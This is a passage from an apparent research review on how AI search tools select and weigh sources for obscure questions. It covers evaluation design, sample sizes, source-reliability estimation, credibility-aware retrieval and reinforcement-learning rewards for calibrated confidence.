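The test should also count only pages that address the question as candidates. Otherwise, the "best" source might be a well-researched history of a different abbey. When an answer has several citations, the one supporting its main claim matters most. The test should count abstentions separately, because a model that abstains has no source regret and could otherwise get a perfect score by never answering.

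### Recording what the model could have cited

Measuring regret requires a record of the candidate pages, which most audits lack. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the citations that users see, and Seo and colleagues collected only cited pages. Amani and colleagues recorded both search results and citations in 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found that the models tended to cite popular pages, but they did not grade the pages for reliability. They also cannot release the conversations, which are private.

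The alternative is to save one set of search results and show it to every model. Walters and colleagues did this with ten results per fact. If the page with the right answer was missing from the top ten, they inserted it at a random position. Because a good page is always available, this method works well for studying how models choose sources, but it cannot show what happens when good pages are scarce.

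A small change would make it a direct test of scarcity. Researchers could ask the same obscure question twice, once with the good page among the results and once without it, and do the same for a famous question. If models chose sources equally well for both questions when the supply of good pages was the same, scarcity would be the better explanation of the gap in real searches.

A model writes its own queries, so it may search for something the researchers did not save. A fixed collection of pages avoids this problem. *RAVine* (2025), a test of search-using models, provides about 11 million web documents that a model can search freely, and *UniACE* (2026) moved the BrowseComp questions into a similar local collection. RAVine's relevance labels show whether a page addresses a question. A forum post with the wrong date for the abbot's death can still be relevant, so reliability would need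 separate labels.

*Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026) uses a simpler set-up. It gives a model five passages per question and asks it to predict each passage's share of the citation, telling it that direct relevance matters most and apparent authority much less. The same format could test reliability if specialists graded the passages first.

Results from saved pages may not carry over to ordinary use. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna skipped opening pages far more often with its own search tool than with the saved results. Searching only old pages also does not reproduce the results a search would have returned at the time. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, limits searches to content from before a cutoff date. In its checks, the search slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search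 does. Anyone testing obscure pages would need to check for this bias.

The best compromise may be to run the questions live, save everything the search returns, and then replay the saved results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends publishing the raw search results and testing all models within a short period. Researchers should also ask famous and obscure questions in a random order. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the rate of unsuitable sources was 24.8% in the first half of the 15-day collection period and 27.5% in the second. If all the famous questions were asked first, a change like this could create a gap of that size between famous and obscure questions.

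### How many questions?

Suppose the rate of unsuitable sources is 27% for well-known questions, the overall rate in CiteTrace, and 37% for obscure ones, and that each question counts once, as suitable or unsuitable. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of questions needed in each group is then:

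*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.10² ≈ 337

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next two terms measure how much the results vary by chance in each group, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. The formula gives about 340 questions per group, so the 680 questions described above would be just enough. Because half of them are obscure, half are disputed and half are hard to check, the same set could test each property in turn.

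Smaller effects take many more questions to detect. Telling 27% from 32% would take about 1,300 questions per group. For an effect of the same size, testing whether obscurity matters more for disputed questions than for undisputed ones would take about four times as many questions as testing obscurity alone.

It is tempting to save effort by asking 34 questions ten times each, which also gives 340 answers. But ten answers to one question mostly draw on the same few pages, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Asking about one abbot ten times reveals a lot about that abbot and very little about obscure questions in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out the standard correction, called the design effect:

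design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (answers per question − 1)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. If *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect for ten answers per question is 8.2, and 340 answers carry about as much information as 41 independent ones.

Treating related citations or questions as independent makes results seem too certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was about three times as large as the one that treated every question as independent. The margin of error for a test of AI search tools also needs to account for the links between citations in one answer and between questions about the same abbey.

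Repeating questions still helps somewhat, because search results change from run to run. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A sensible plan is to ask each question two to four times, average the results into one score per question, and use the rest of the budget for new questions.

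*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for these calculations, including corrections for making many comparisons. Without them, a study that compared ten models on three properties would probably find one or two of its 30 comparisons significant by chance. The figure of 340 questions per group is for testing a single system. Testing one company's search tool provides little evidence about the others, however many questions are used.

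### When nobody has graded the site

All of these calculations require knowing how reliable each page is, but many of the pages the test is about have no existing rating.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to grading any page. The researchers took 20 questions from each of five collections, on subjects ranging from shopping to contested debates, and gathered 3,996 sources from eight language models, three AI search tools and Google. A language model scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including relevance, factual accuracy, author, ownership, the site's reputation and page layout. GPT-5 came first, with 89.1 out of 100, and Google came seventh, with 79.9. The search tool from GenseeAI, where one of the researchers works, came third.

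Many of these criteria measure how trustworthy a page looks. For reputation, a government or .edu address scores 5, while a small site with no history scores 3. A page with no information about its owner loses points for ownership. A student's unchecked essay on a .edu site would therefore get full marks for reputation, while a careful historian's page could lose points for ownership because it has no contact address.

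Even the score for factual accuracy is doubtful on obscure subjects. The language model that grades the pages receives the question and each page's address and text. These show whether a page gives references, but they offer little way to check a detail such as whether an abbot died in 1312 or 1321.

Jin and colleagues compared the grader's scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages. Its scores differed from the students' average by 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Jin and colleagues also used those pages to choose the examples in the grader's instructions, so it may agree less closely with people on new pages, particularly unusual ones.

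Jin and colleagues found that all 12 systems had higher source scores on contested debate questions than on questions that require combining several facts, by about nine points out of 100 on average. This gap would fit the claim that AI search tools rely on weaker sources for obscure questions if the second group were more obscure, but the study did not measure popularity. The two groups also differ in wording and type of task, and the overall score includes relevance, which was lowest on the questions that combine facts. The agreement among the systems adds little evidence because they all answered the same 40 questions.

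Jin and colleagues also tested two search tools, Tavily and Gensee, with two DeepSeek models, which begins to separate the effect of the search tool from that of the model. Switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the source score of the non-reasoning model from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered that of the reasoning model from 75.8 to 74.1, so the better tool evidently depends on the model. But because they scored only the sources in the final answers, they could not calculate how much better the models might have done by choosing different sources from the same search results.

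Specialists could grade the candidate pages by hand, without knowing which ones a model had cited. They would judge the particular claim, for example by comparing a page's date with the manuscript. With 15 candidates for each of 680 questions and 20 minutes per page, the grading would take 3,400 hours, or about two years of full-time work. It would also need many different specialists, since the question about the abbot needs a medievalist and one about a rare disease needs a doctor. If researchers kept only the questions they could find specialists for, they would lose the most obscure ones.

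Noisy grades can make a model's choices look worse than they are. Suppose ten pages all have a true reliability of 0.40, and the graders' errors are typically about 0.10. The highest of the ten grades will average about 0.55 by luck, while the cited page's grade will average 0.40. The model's regret will then appear to be about 0.15 when it is really zero. If the errors are half as large on famous questions, the false regret there is about 0.08, so models would seem to choose worse on obscure questions only because graders know less about them. Researchers can remove most of this error by having two groups grade every page independently, then using the first group's grades to pick the best page and the second's to calculate regret.

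Pages that nobody can grade should stay in the results as unknown. Suppose a model cites 100 pages for each kind of question:

| | Graded pages | Weak among the graded | Rate if every ungraded page is reliable | Rate if every ungraded page is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known questions | 90 | 18 (20%) | 18% | 28% |
| Obscure questions | 50 | 15 (30%) | 15% | 65% |

Among the graded pages, the share of weak sources is ten percentage points higher for obscure questions. But the true share for obscure questions could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, so the data do not show which group has more weak sources. Grading even a random sample of the 50 ungraded pages would narrow that range, while adding questions would not.

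### Sorting CiteTrace by question views

A cheaper first step is to reuse the CiteTrace data. Seo and colleagues published the question, the model, the type of source and the suitability score for each of the 761,495 citations. Their main table has no measure of popularity, but the questions came from Stack Exchange, which shows how many times people have viewed each one. The analysis could go as follows:

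1. Match each question to its view count, and divide by the question's age, because older questions have had longer to collect views.
2. Rank the questions within each of the 28 communities. Programming questions get far more traffic than questions about pets, and the suitability grid is stricter for medicine than for cooking.
3. Calculate one score per question, such as the share of unsuitable citations averaged over the ten models.
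4. Compare the least-viewed quarter of each community with the most-viewed quarter.

That would put 2,800 questions in each group, enough to detect a difference of between three and four percentage points even if each question supplied only one citation. It would need no new searches or grading.

View counts introduce a bias because search engines send people to popular Stack Exchange threads, so a much-viewed question's own thread often ranks near the top of the results. A model may cite that thread, which scores 5 on the grid for programming and 1 for medicine. Rerunning the analysis without citations to the original thread would show how much this bias matters.

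The range of popularity is also narrow, because Seo and colleagues required a minimum score that removed 91% of the posts they started with. Even the least-viewed quarter would therefore contain only well-liked questions, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about cases like the abbot. Their software also failed to retrieve about 68% of the citations to forums. If models cite forums more often for little-viewed questions, the missing pages could hide the effect, so the analysis should check whether the share of missing pages rises as views fall.

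CiteTrace could show whether less popular questions get less suitable types of source, but it has no record of the pages that the models passed over, so it could not show whether they had anything better to cite.

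## How can a model be taught to judge how reliable a source is?

Researchers have found several ways to make a model rely less on unreliable pages, and most work well in tests. But nearly all need either several independent sources to compare or a label showing how credible each page is. An obscure question often has neither, so the model must judge a single page by other evidence, and these methods do little to train models to do that.

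### Estimating reliability from agreement

If a source usually agrees with other sources, it probably deserves more weight when they disagree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use this idea to estimate reliability without checking any facts by hand:

1. A model answers a set of questions from each source separately. It replies "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant, and a second program discards answers that the source's text does not support.
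2. Every source starts with the same weight, and the answer with the most weight behind it wins each question.
3. A source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
4. Its new weight is *N* × *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The vote then runs again, until the weights settle.

Suppose five sites cover an abbey, and the model asks ten questions about it. Two reliable sites answer every question correctly. The other three each answer only four correctly, and they all make different mistakes. No wrong answer gets more than one vote, so the right answer always wins. The reliable sites match the winning answer every time, so each gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The weak sites match it four times out of ten, so each gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.

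The next question is when the abbot died. The two reliable sites give 1312, and the three weak ones all happen to give 1321. 1321 would win a simple majority vote, but 1312 wins the weighted vote by 8 to 3.

Hwang and colleagues used simulated sources with known reliability in most of their tests. In one test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while the weighted vote held up well.

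They also tried the method on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, checking each claim against Google News results:

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Actual share | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% | 95% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93% |
| X account | 66.0% | 73.8% | 80% |

The method did worst on the X account, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of other sources on its recent posts. They warn that specialised topics have the same problem. If only one page gives the date of the abbot's death, that date wins the vote however little weight the page carries.

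Tests of such methods also tend to favour well-covered questions. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a similar method and how the researchers looked for real web pages to test it on. Of the more than 1,000 questions they started with, only 43 had at least three clearly truthful sources and one that conflicted with them. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a method that spreads trust between related documents. Its tests avoid this shortage by using artificial contradictions.

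### When sources copy one another

Now suppose the three weak sites took their answers from the same forum post. They are still right four times out of ten, but they all make the same mistakes. They therefore outvote the reliable sites three to two in the first round, and the method rewards them for matching the result:

| | Weak sites make separate mistakes | Weak sites copy one post |
|---|---|---|
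| Weight of each reliable site | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of each weak site | 1 | 4 |
| Total weight for 1312 (reliable sites) | 8 | 2 |
| Total weight for 1321 (weak sites) | 3 | 12 |

The sites are exactly as accurate as before, but the method now ranks them backwards, and repeating the vote does not fix it.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same reversal among AI models answering multiple-choice questions. Many of the 13 set-ups were variants of the same underlying model, so they made similar mistakes, and standard methods rated the largest group of weak set-ups as the most reliable. To correct this, Berti-Equille gives each member of a group of *k* similar models a weight of 1/*k*, so the group counts as about one vote. On 10,000 questions, this weighting was 70.7% accurate, compared with 67.4% for a simple majority vote.

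The remedy makes results worse when the largest group is also the best one. Across 2,852 combinations of models and tests, Berti-Equille found no statistic that could identify this case without using some known answers.

The abbey example has the same difficulty. If the model has data showing that three sites copied one post, it can count them as one vote, and 1312 wins by two to one. If it has data only on how often the sites agree, it will also count the two reliable sites as one vote, because they are always right and so always agree. The vote is then tied. To break the tie, the model needs evidence of copying, such as identical sentences or links to the same post.

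Training can at least stop a model from being swayed by repetition alone. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a social media user's claim could outweigh a government source, and they retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to reduce this effect. They showed one copy of the model two conflicting tables, with one table repeated, and trained it to give answers closer to those of an unchanged copy that saw each table once.

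This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% in two comparisons. The model also kept most or all of its original preference for government sources, although its training had used only newspapers and private individuals. But the repeated tables were identical, while websites often reword what they copy. The training also preserves whatever preferences the model started with, so it does not help the model decide whether the original post was any good.

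### Training on credibility labels

Another approach is to tell the model how credible each document is. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that existing models made little use of credibility labels, so they trained models to use them. They prepared about 15,000 examples in which each document or sentence was labelled as having high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answers and had it write explanations that referred to the labels, then trained the models to produce similar explanations.

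One test was a news quiz in which AI-written fake news made up half to three quarters of the documents. A version of Mistral-7B with this training scored 0.613 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.315 with the same labels.

The models had learned to follow labels, but not to produce them. The researchers labelled the quiz articles knowing which were fake. In the training examples, the labels came from a search program and measured only how well the text matched the question. Such labels would rank the forum post that names the abbot above the university catalogue that lists him in Latin.

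Hwang and colleagues object that labels based on a site's reputation do not suit little-known sources, and that reputation may not match reliability. Labelling every unrated site "low" would penalise careful small sites along with weak ones, as strict filters do. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off for services that search only a hand-picked collection, where the sources can be trusted but do not cover every question.

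Labelling sources by type avoids having to rate every site. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that reorders search results using reliability scores set by hand for each type. In a test with 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the measured rate of deliberately misleading documents fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28.

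The model could also write the labels itself. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to judge how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19. Obscure questions may leave more room for improvement, but the model also knows less about them to help it judge the sources.

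A single reliability label for a whole page can hide one wrong date among nine correct ones. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits documents into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the abbot / died in / 1312". A language model scores the credibility of each claim, and the system builds its answer from claims that are both credible and relevant. It outperformed earlier methods on three sets of multi-step questions with planted falsehoods.

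On an obscure subject, though, the scoring model rarely has enough information to assess a bare claim like this. Splitting up the page can also remove useful evidence, such as the author's name, a footnote, or the word "probably".

### Reducing attention to weak text

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses credibility scores without retraining the model. As a language model writes, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight that affects how much that piece influences the next word. It calculates many sets of these weights, each in a component called an attention head. Llama3-8B, a small open model, has 1,024 attention heads.

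The researchers first looked for the attention heads through which misinformation most affected the model's answers. They gave the model 100 questions, each with one false document among the good ones. They then reduced one head's attention to the false document and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. In the heads with the largest effects, their method multiplies the attention to each document by that document's credibility score, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

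The table shows how often Llama3-8B answered correctly on two sets of general knowledge questions when given four passages from Wikipedia and, in every row except the first, one false document.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No false document | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| False document, no defence | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Less attention, perfect credibility scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |
| Less attention, scores from GPT-3.5 | 30.7% | 62.2% |
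| Removal of documents with low GPT-3.5 scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |

Reducing attention to low-scoring documents worked better than removing them, perhaps because a wrongly scored document could still contribute something. The method worked better with perfect scores than with GPT-3.5's, especially on Natural Questions. Scores are likely to be even less accurate on obscure subjects, where the scoring model has less information to draw on.

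The way the method rescales credibility scores causes a further problem when every page is weak. The new score is:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The formula converts page scores of 6, 8 and 10 out of 10 to 0, 0.5 and 1. It gives the same values to three poor pages that score 2, 3 and 4, so the best of them still gets full attention. If there is only one page, the formula divides zero by zero. The obvious fix is to leave the model's attention unchanged, but then a lone forum post has as much influence as a lone parish register.

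### Rewards for using sources well

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists the rewards researchers have used for models that search. The simplest is based on whether the final answer is right.

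That reward could teach a model to judge sources indirectly, because a model that keeps choosing bad pages will often get the answer wrong. But it requires questions with known answers, which are usually well documented. The model also has to be trained on both good and bad sites, and many of these systems search only Wikipedia.

Some rewards sound as if they teach a model to judge sources but measure something else. The "evidence quality" reward in the survey measures whether the evidence leads to the right answer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *SOAR* as "source-aware", but the sources are the model's memory and the retrieved text. The model labels which of the two it used and earns a reward if its answer matches. This cut the rate of fabricated evidence to about 4%, compared with 16% for an earlier system. The training addresses models ignoring the pages they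 find, but it does not teach them which pages are reliable.

Training for long research reports often includes a reward for citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) and *Dr.Credit* (2026), this reward depends on whether the cited text supports the claim and whether the citation is valid. A model that gives 1321 and cites the forum post would therefore receive the full citation reward. Such rewards improve fidelity to the cited text, but they could lead models to use weaker sources if blogs and forums are easier to match than official records.

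Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, come closer to rewarding source quality. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the citations looked like independent support but traced back to too few separate origins, often just one. The researchers' reward comes from a series of checks that stops at the first failure:

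| First check that the answer fails | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its main claim cites a relevant document | 0 |
| At least two cited sources support the claim | 0.17 |
| Those sources are independent | 0.33 |
| The answer notices any conflict between sources | 0.50 |
| It combines the sources fairly, or says which ones disagree | 0.67 |
| It settles a conflict by weighing authority, date and consistency | 0.83 |
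| None | 1 |

The researchers trained a small model to carry out these checks and used its scores to train Qwen3-8B on fixed sets of search results. A separate model judged 512 answers from before and after the training, and the average reward rose from about 0.31 to 0.53. Much of the gain came from reducing the number of answers that failed the first and most basic check, from 186 to 20. The number that passed every check rose from 25 to 50. Because the search results were fixed, Qwen3-8B could not learn to look for better pages.

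On an obscure question, this reward can favour the wrong behaviour. If the only good source is one archive page, an honest answer that cites it earns 0.17, while an answer that cites three copies of a forum post earns 0.33. Two unrelated blogs that agree can earn the full reward, because authority affects the score only when sources conflict.

Zhao and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that when all the support comes from one origin, no truthful answer can score above 0.33, and they analyse those questions separately. A fairer reward would compare each answer with the best one its search results allow, much as source regret does. The answer citing the archive would then receive the full reward.

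### Judging a lone source

When a search finds only one page about the abbot's death, the model can still look for signs that the author knew the answer.

A named author helps if the model can find the person's other work on the abbey, or a historian who cites it. The name alone is weak evidence because anyone can invent one, and rewarding a model in training for favoring pages with bylines would soon lead to more pages with false bylines.

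References to primary documents, such as registers and charters, are harder to fake convincingly. If the page cites a particular volume of a bishop's register, the model can check whether the archive's catalogue lists that volume. The model often cannot confirm the date, because the archive may not have put the volume online. But if the volume does not exist, the model has a strong reason to distrust the page.

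A motive to mislead also matters, and a model can often find one without a rating for the site. For their purpose score, Seo and colleagues use software that judges from a page's text whether the page is meant to inform, discuss or promote. A hotel beside the village bridge might profit from calling the bridge the oldest in the county. An author is unlikely to lie about the abbot's death, but may still have guessed.

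The model can also test the page on neighbouring facts, meaning other claims on the same page that it can check elsewhere. Suppose half of such pages are careful and get 95% of their facts right, while the other half are careless and get 60% right. The model checks five neighbouring facts:

| Neighbouring facts that are right | Chance that the page is careful | Chance that its date is right |
|---|---|---|
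| None checked yet | 50% | 78% |
| 5 of 5 | 91% | 92% |
| 4 of 5 | 44% | 75% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 62% |

Five correct facts make the date much more believable, while two mistakes make it little more believable than the typical fact on a careless page. The percentages are invented, but other evidence suggests that a few checks can help a lot. Berti-Equille found that with 20 known answers, choosing the most accurate AI model beat every voting method on three of the four tests. The experiment with the politicians also shows that a source's other claims can be used to judge its reliability, although Hwang and colleagues had at least 104 claims from each source and a history society's page may have only a handful.

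The neighbouring facts used to check a source should be about as hard to find as the claim in question. A forum user can copy an abbey's founding date from Wikipedia and then guess when its abbot died. Propagandists can also surround a false claim with true ones.

No method described here trains a model to combine all four kinds of evidence, but a 2026 review, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, suggests how researchers could test for this skill. It calls it an open question how a system should choose between conflicting sources. It proposes varying dates and provenance separately from how persuasively a claim is written, and counting how often a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. To test a model on a single page, researchers could keep the wording the same and change only whether the cited register exists or whether the neighbouring facts are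 right. A model that judges well should become less confident if the register doesn't exist, and smoother prose shouldn't make it more confident.

Training on such pages would need many questions with known answers. Researchers could choose well-documented facts that became public after the model's earlier training, so that it cannot answer from memory, and show it only one page about each. Those pages may still differ from the ones on obscure subjects, since an author writing about a well-documented fact can easily look it up, while the abbot's biographer may have had to guess.

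## Can a model be trained to be more cautious where checking is harder?

A model can probably be trained this way, but experiments have tested only parts of the idea. Researchers have trained models to state confidence that better matches their accuracy, and one team has trained a model to answer less often when the user demands more certainty. None of these experiments made the model's caution depend on how hard an answer is to check. The main obstacle is that this training needs answers that have been marked right or wrong, and few are available for questions where checking is hard.

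### Confidence and caution

Confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Caution is how much confidence it requires before stating the answer without a warning. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that the town library opens on Saturdays and a 70% chance that the abbot died in 1312. The model's confidence should be 70% in both cases. But it has more reason to add a warning to the abbot's date, because a reader who finds the library closed will know the answer was wrong, while a wrong date is harder to notice.

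The stated confidence about the abbot should reflect the strength of the evidence, because a historian deciding whether to use the date needs the real figure. Lowering it to 50% because nobody can check the date would be a mistake, since difficulty of checking is not evidence that a date is false. Weak evidence and difficult checking often go together on obscure questions, but a scholar's edition of the bishop's register might justify 95% confidence even if only one library owns a copy.

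*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) similarly separates a search-using model's confidence, which it treats as a judgment, from the actions based on that judgment, which are answering, searching again or deferring. It also found that a correction to the model's confidence has to be updated as the search proceeds. A correction fitted before the models had searched still helped after one or two retrievals, but after three it was worse than no correction for all three models tested.

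### How much confidence is enough?

Suppose a right answer, stated flatly, is worth 1 point. An error that users notice costs 1 point and an unnoticed one costs 4, because people go on relying on it. A hedged answer or an abstention is worth 0. If users notice a share *n* of errors, the average cost of an error is:

*L* = *n* × 1 + (1 − *n*) × 4 = 4 − 3*n*

An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is above zero, and so better than hedging, when:

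*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If users notice 80% of errors, *L* is 1.6 and the model should state an answer flatly when its confidence is above 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. If they notice 10%, *L* is 3.7 and the threshold rises to 3.7/4.7, or about 79%. A model that is 70% confident should therefore state its answer flatly about the library but not about the abbot.

The thresholds depend on how much worse an unnoticed error is than a noticed one. If both carried a 1-point penalty, the threshold would be 50% for both questions. If the penalty for an unnoticed error were 20 points, as it might be for a drug dose, the thresholds would be about 83% and 95%. A wrong date for the abbot may do so little harm that the model needs no special caution, however hard the date is to check.

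The real noticing rates may also be closer together than 80% and 10%. In the earlier calculation, where a tenth of users check, users notice 8% of the errors about a famous subject and 2% of those about an obscure one, which puts the thresholds at 79% and 80%. With so few people checking, the rule requires caution on nearly every subject, and only slightly more on obscure ones. The gap would widen if the count included errors reported by journalists or other users, since those reports mostly concern popular questions.

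### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning often gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so a guess can raise its score but not lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions instead of admitting they are unsure.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a penalty called the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *q* is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

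*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so the model's average score is highest when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a stated confidence of 70% scores 0.49 on average, 50% scores 0.45 and 100% scores 0.40. The first term, *p*², grows with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

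This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose that, for a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and declining earns nothing. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*, the Brier reward is exactly twice its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training with the Brier reward therefore prepares a model for any threshold, so a developer can wait until after training to decide how cautious it should be.

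Making the penalty harsher can backfire. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward for honest confidence falls below zero for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. The model then does better by giving a useless answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, saw this happen when they trained a small model on questions with some of the source passages removed. On the hardest of these questions, the model was right 9.6% of the time with the doubled penalty and 20.3% with the normal one. When all the passages were present, doubling the penalty made almost no difference. A harsher penalty may therefore do the most harm where sources are scarce.

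Tan and colleagues also tested rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, but under which a model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. Models trained this way tended to be less overconfident than those trained with more lenient rewards, and the most severe reward left a model well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems. Such a reward might suit hard-to-check questions, where claiming too much does more harm than claiming too little, though the researchers did not test it for that purpose.

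### Confidence training in models that search

A common measure of calibration groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Damani and colleagues reduced this calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On six other question sets, including two on factual trivia, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

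Those models read passages that the researchers supplied. Letting a model search for itself seems to make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's confidence in its wrong answers. On one set of everyday questions, the average was 88% without search, 90% with search and 95% after reinforcement learning to search. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it is any good.

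Rewarding a model for reporting its confidence honestly can undo much of this. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and tested it on eight question sets. Two of them, PopQA and SimpleQA, include many little-known facts.

| Training reward | Calibration error, PopQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Average error, all eight sets | Average accuracy |
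|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.415 | 0.651 | 0.518 | 37.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 0.129 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 36.7% |
| DualStake | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.178 | 37.5% |

The DualStake reward works like a bet. The model stakes its stated confidence, limited to between 10% and 90%, and wins that amount if it is right or loses it if it is wrong. In theory, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by betting the maximum, so the reward does not encourage honesty. It still performed about as well as the Brier penalty here. The researchers also found that confidence stated after the last search but before the answer was better calibrated than confidence stated after the answer.

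A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 37% of the time would have no calibration error if it assigned 37% confidence to every answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that, for a model doing simulated household tasks, much of the improvement came from learning its low average success rate. In the DualStake tests, confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 55% with ordinary training to 68% with the Brier penalty and 71% with DualStake, where 50% is chance.

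The Brier penalty can also lower accuracy. When Xuan and colleagues used it at full weight, their smallest model's accuracy on the everyday questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The reason may be that an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so the model gains almost nothing by trying, and its chances on many obscure questions start out about that low. A reward that always scored right answers at least one point above wrong ones kept accuracy at 45.5% and still cut the calibration error from 0.528 to 0.303. In the DualStake tests, however, the Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy.

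Nearly all of these experiments searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A model trained this way learns how much weight to give Wikipedia passages, and it may give a forum post just as much. Xuan and colleagues also tested their trained models with a live web search service and reported better calibration there too, but they did not compare reliable pages with weak ones.

### Making the model follow a threshold

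A model can also learn to take its threshold from the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a required confidence *t* with each question. A right answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. For a required confidence of 79%, the penalty is about 3.7 points, the same as in the calculation for the abbot.

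As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, so it was still not cautious enough to meet the 90% requirement.

An earlier attempt, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had failed because the model behaved much the same whatever the requirement. He and colleagues traced the failure mainly to a routine step in training. The algorithm scores several attempts at the same question by subtracting the average reward from each reward and dividing by the spread. Suppose four of eight attempts decline, earning 0, and four are wrong. If the penalty for an error is 1.6, the average reward is −0.8 and the spread is 0.8, so declining scores +1 and an error −1. If the penalty is 3.7, the scores are still +1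 and −1. Because the division erases the difference between the two penalties, the new method leaves it out.

The method did little for obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of the requirement by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. The model had no search tool. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves a model with less basis for telling good answers from bad ones.

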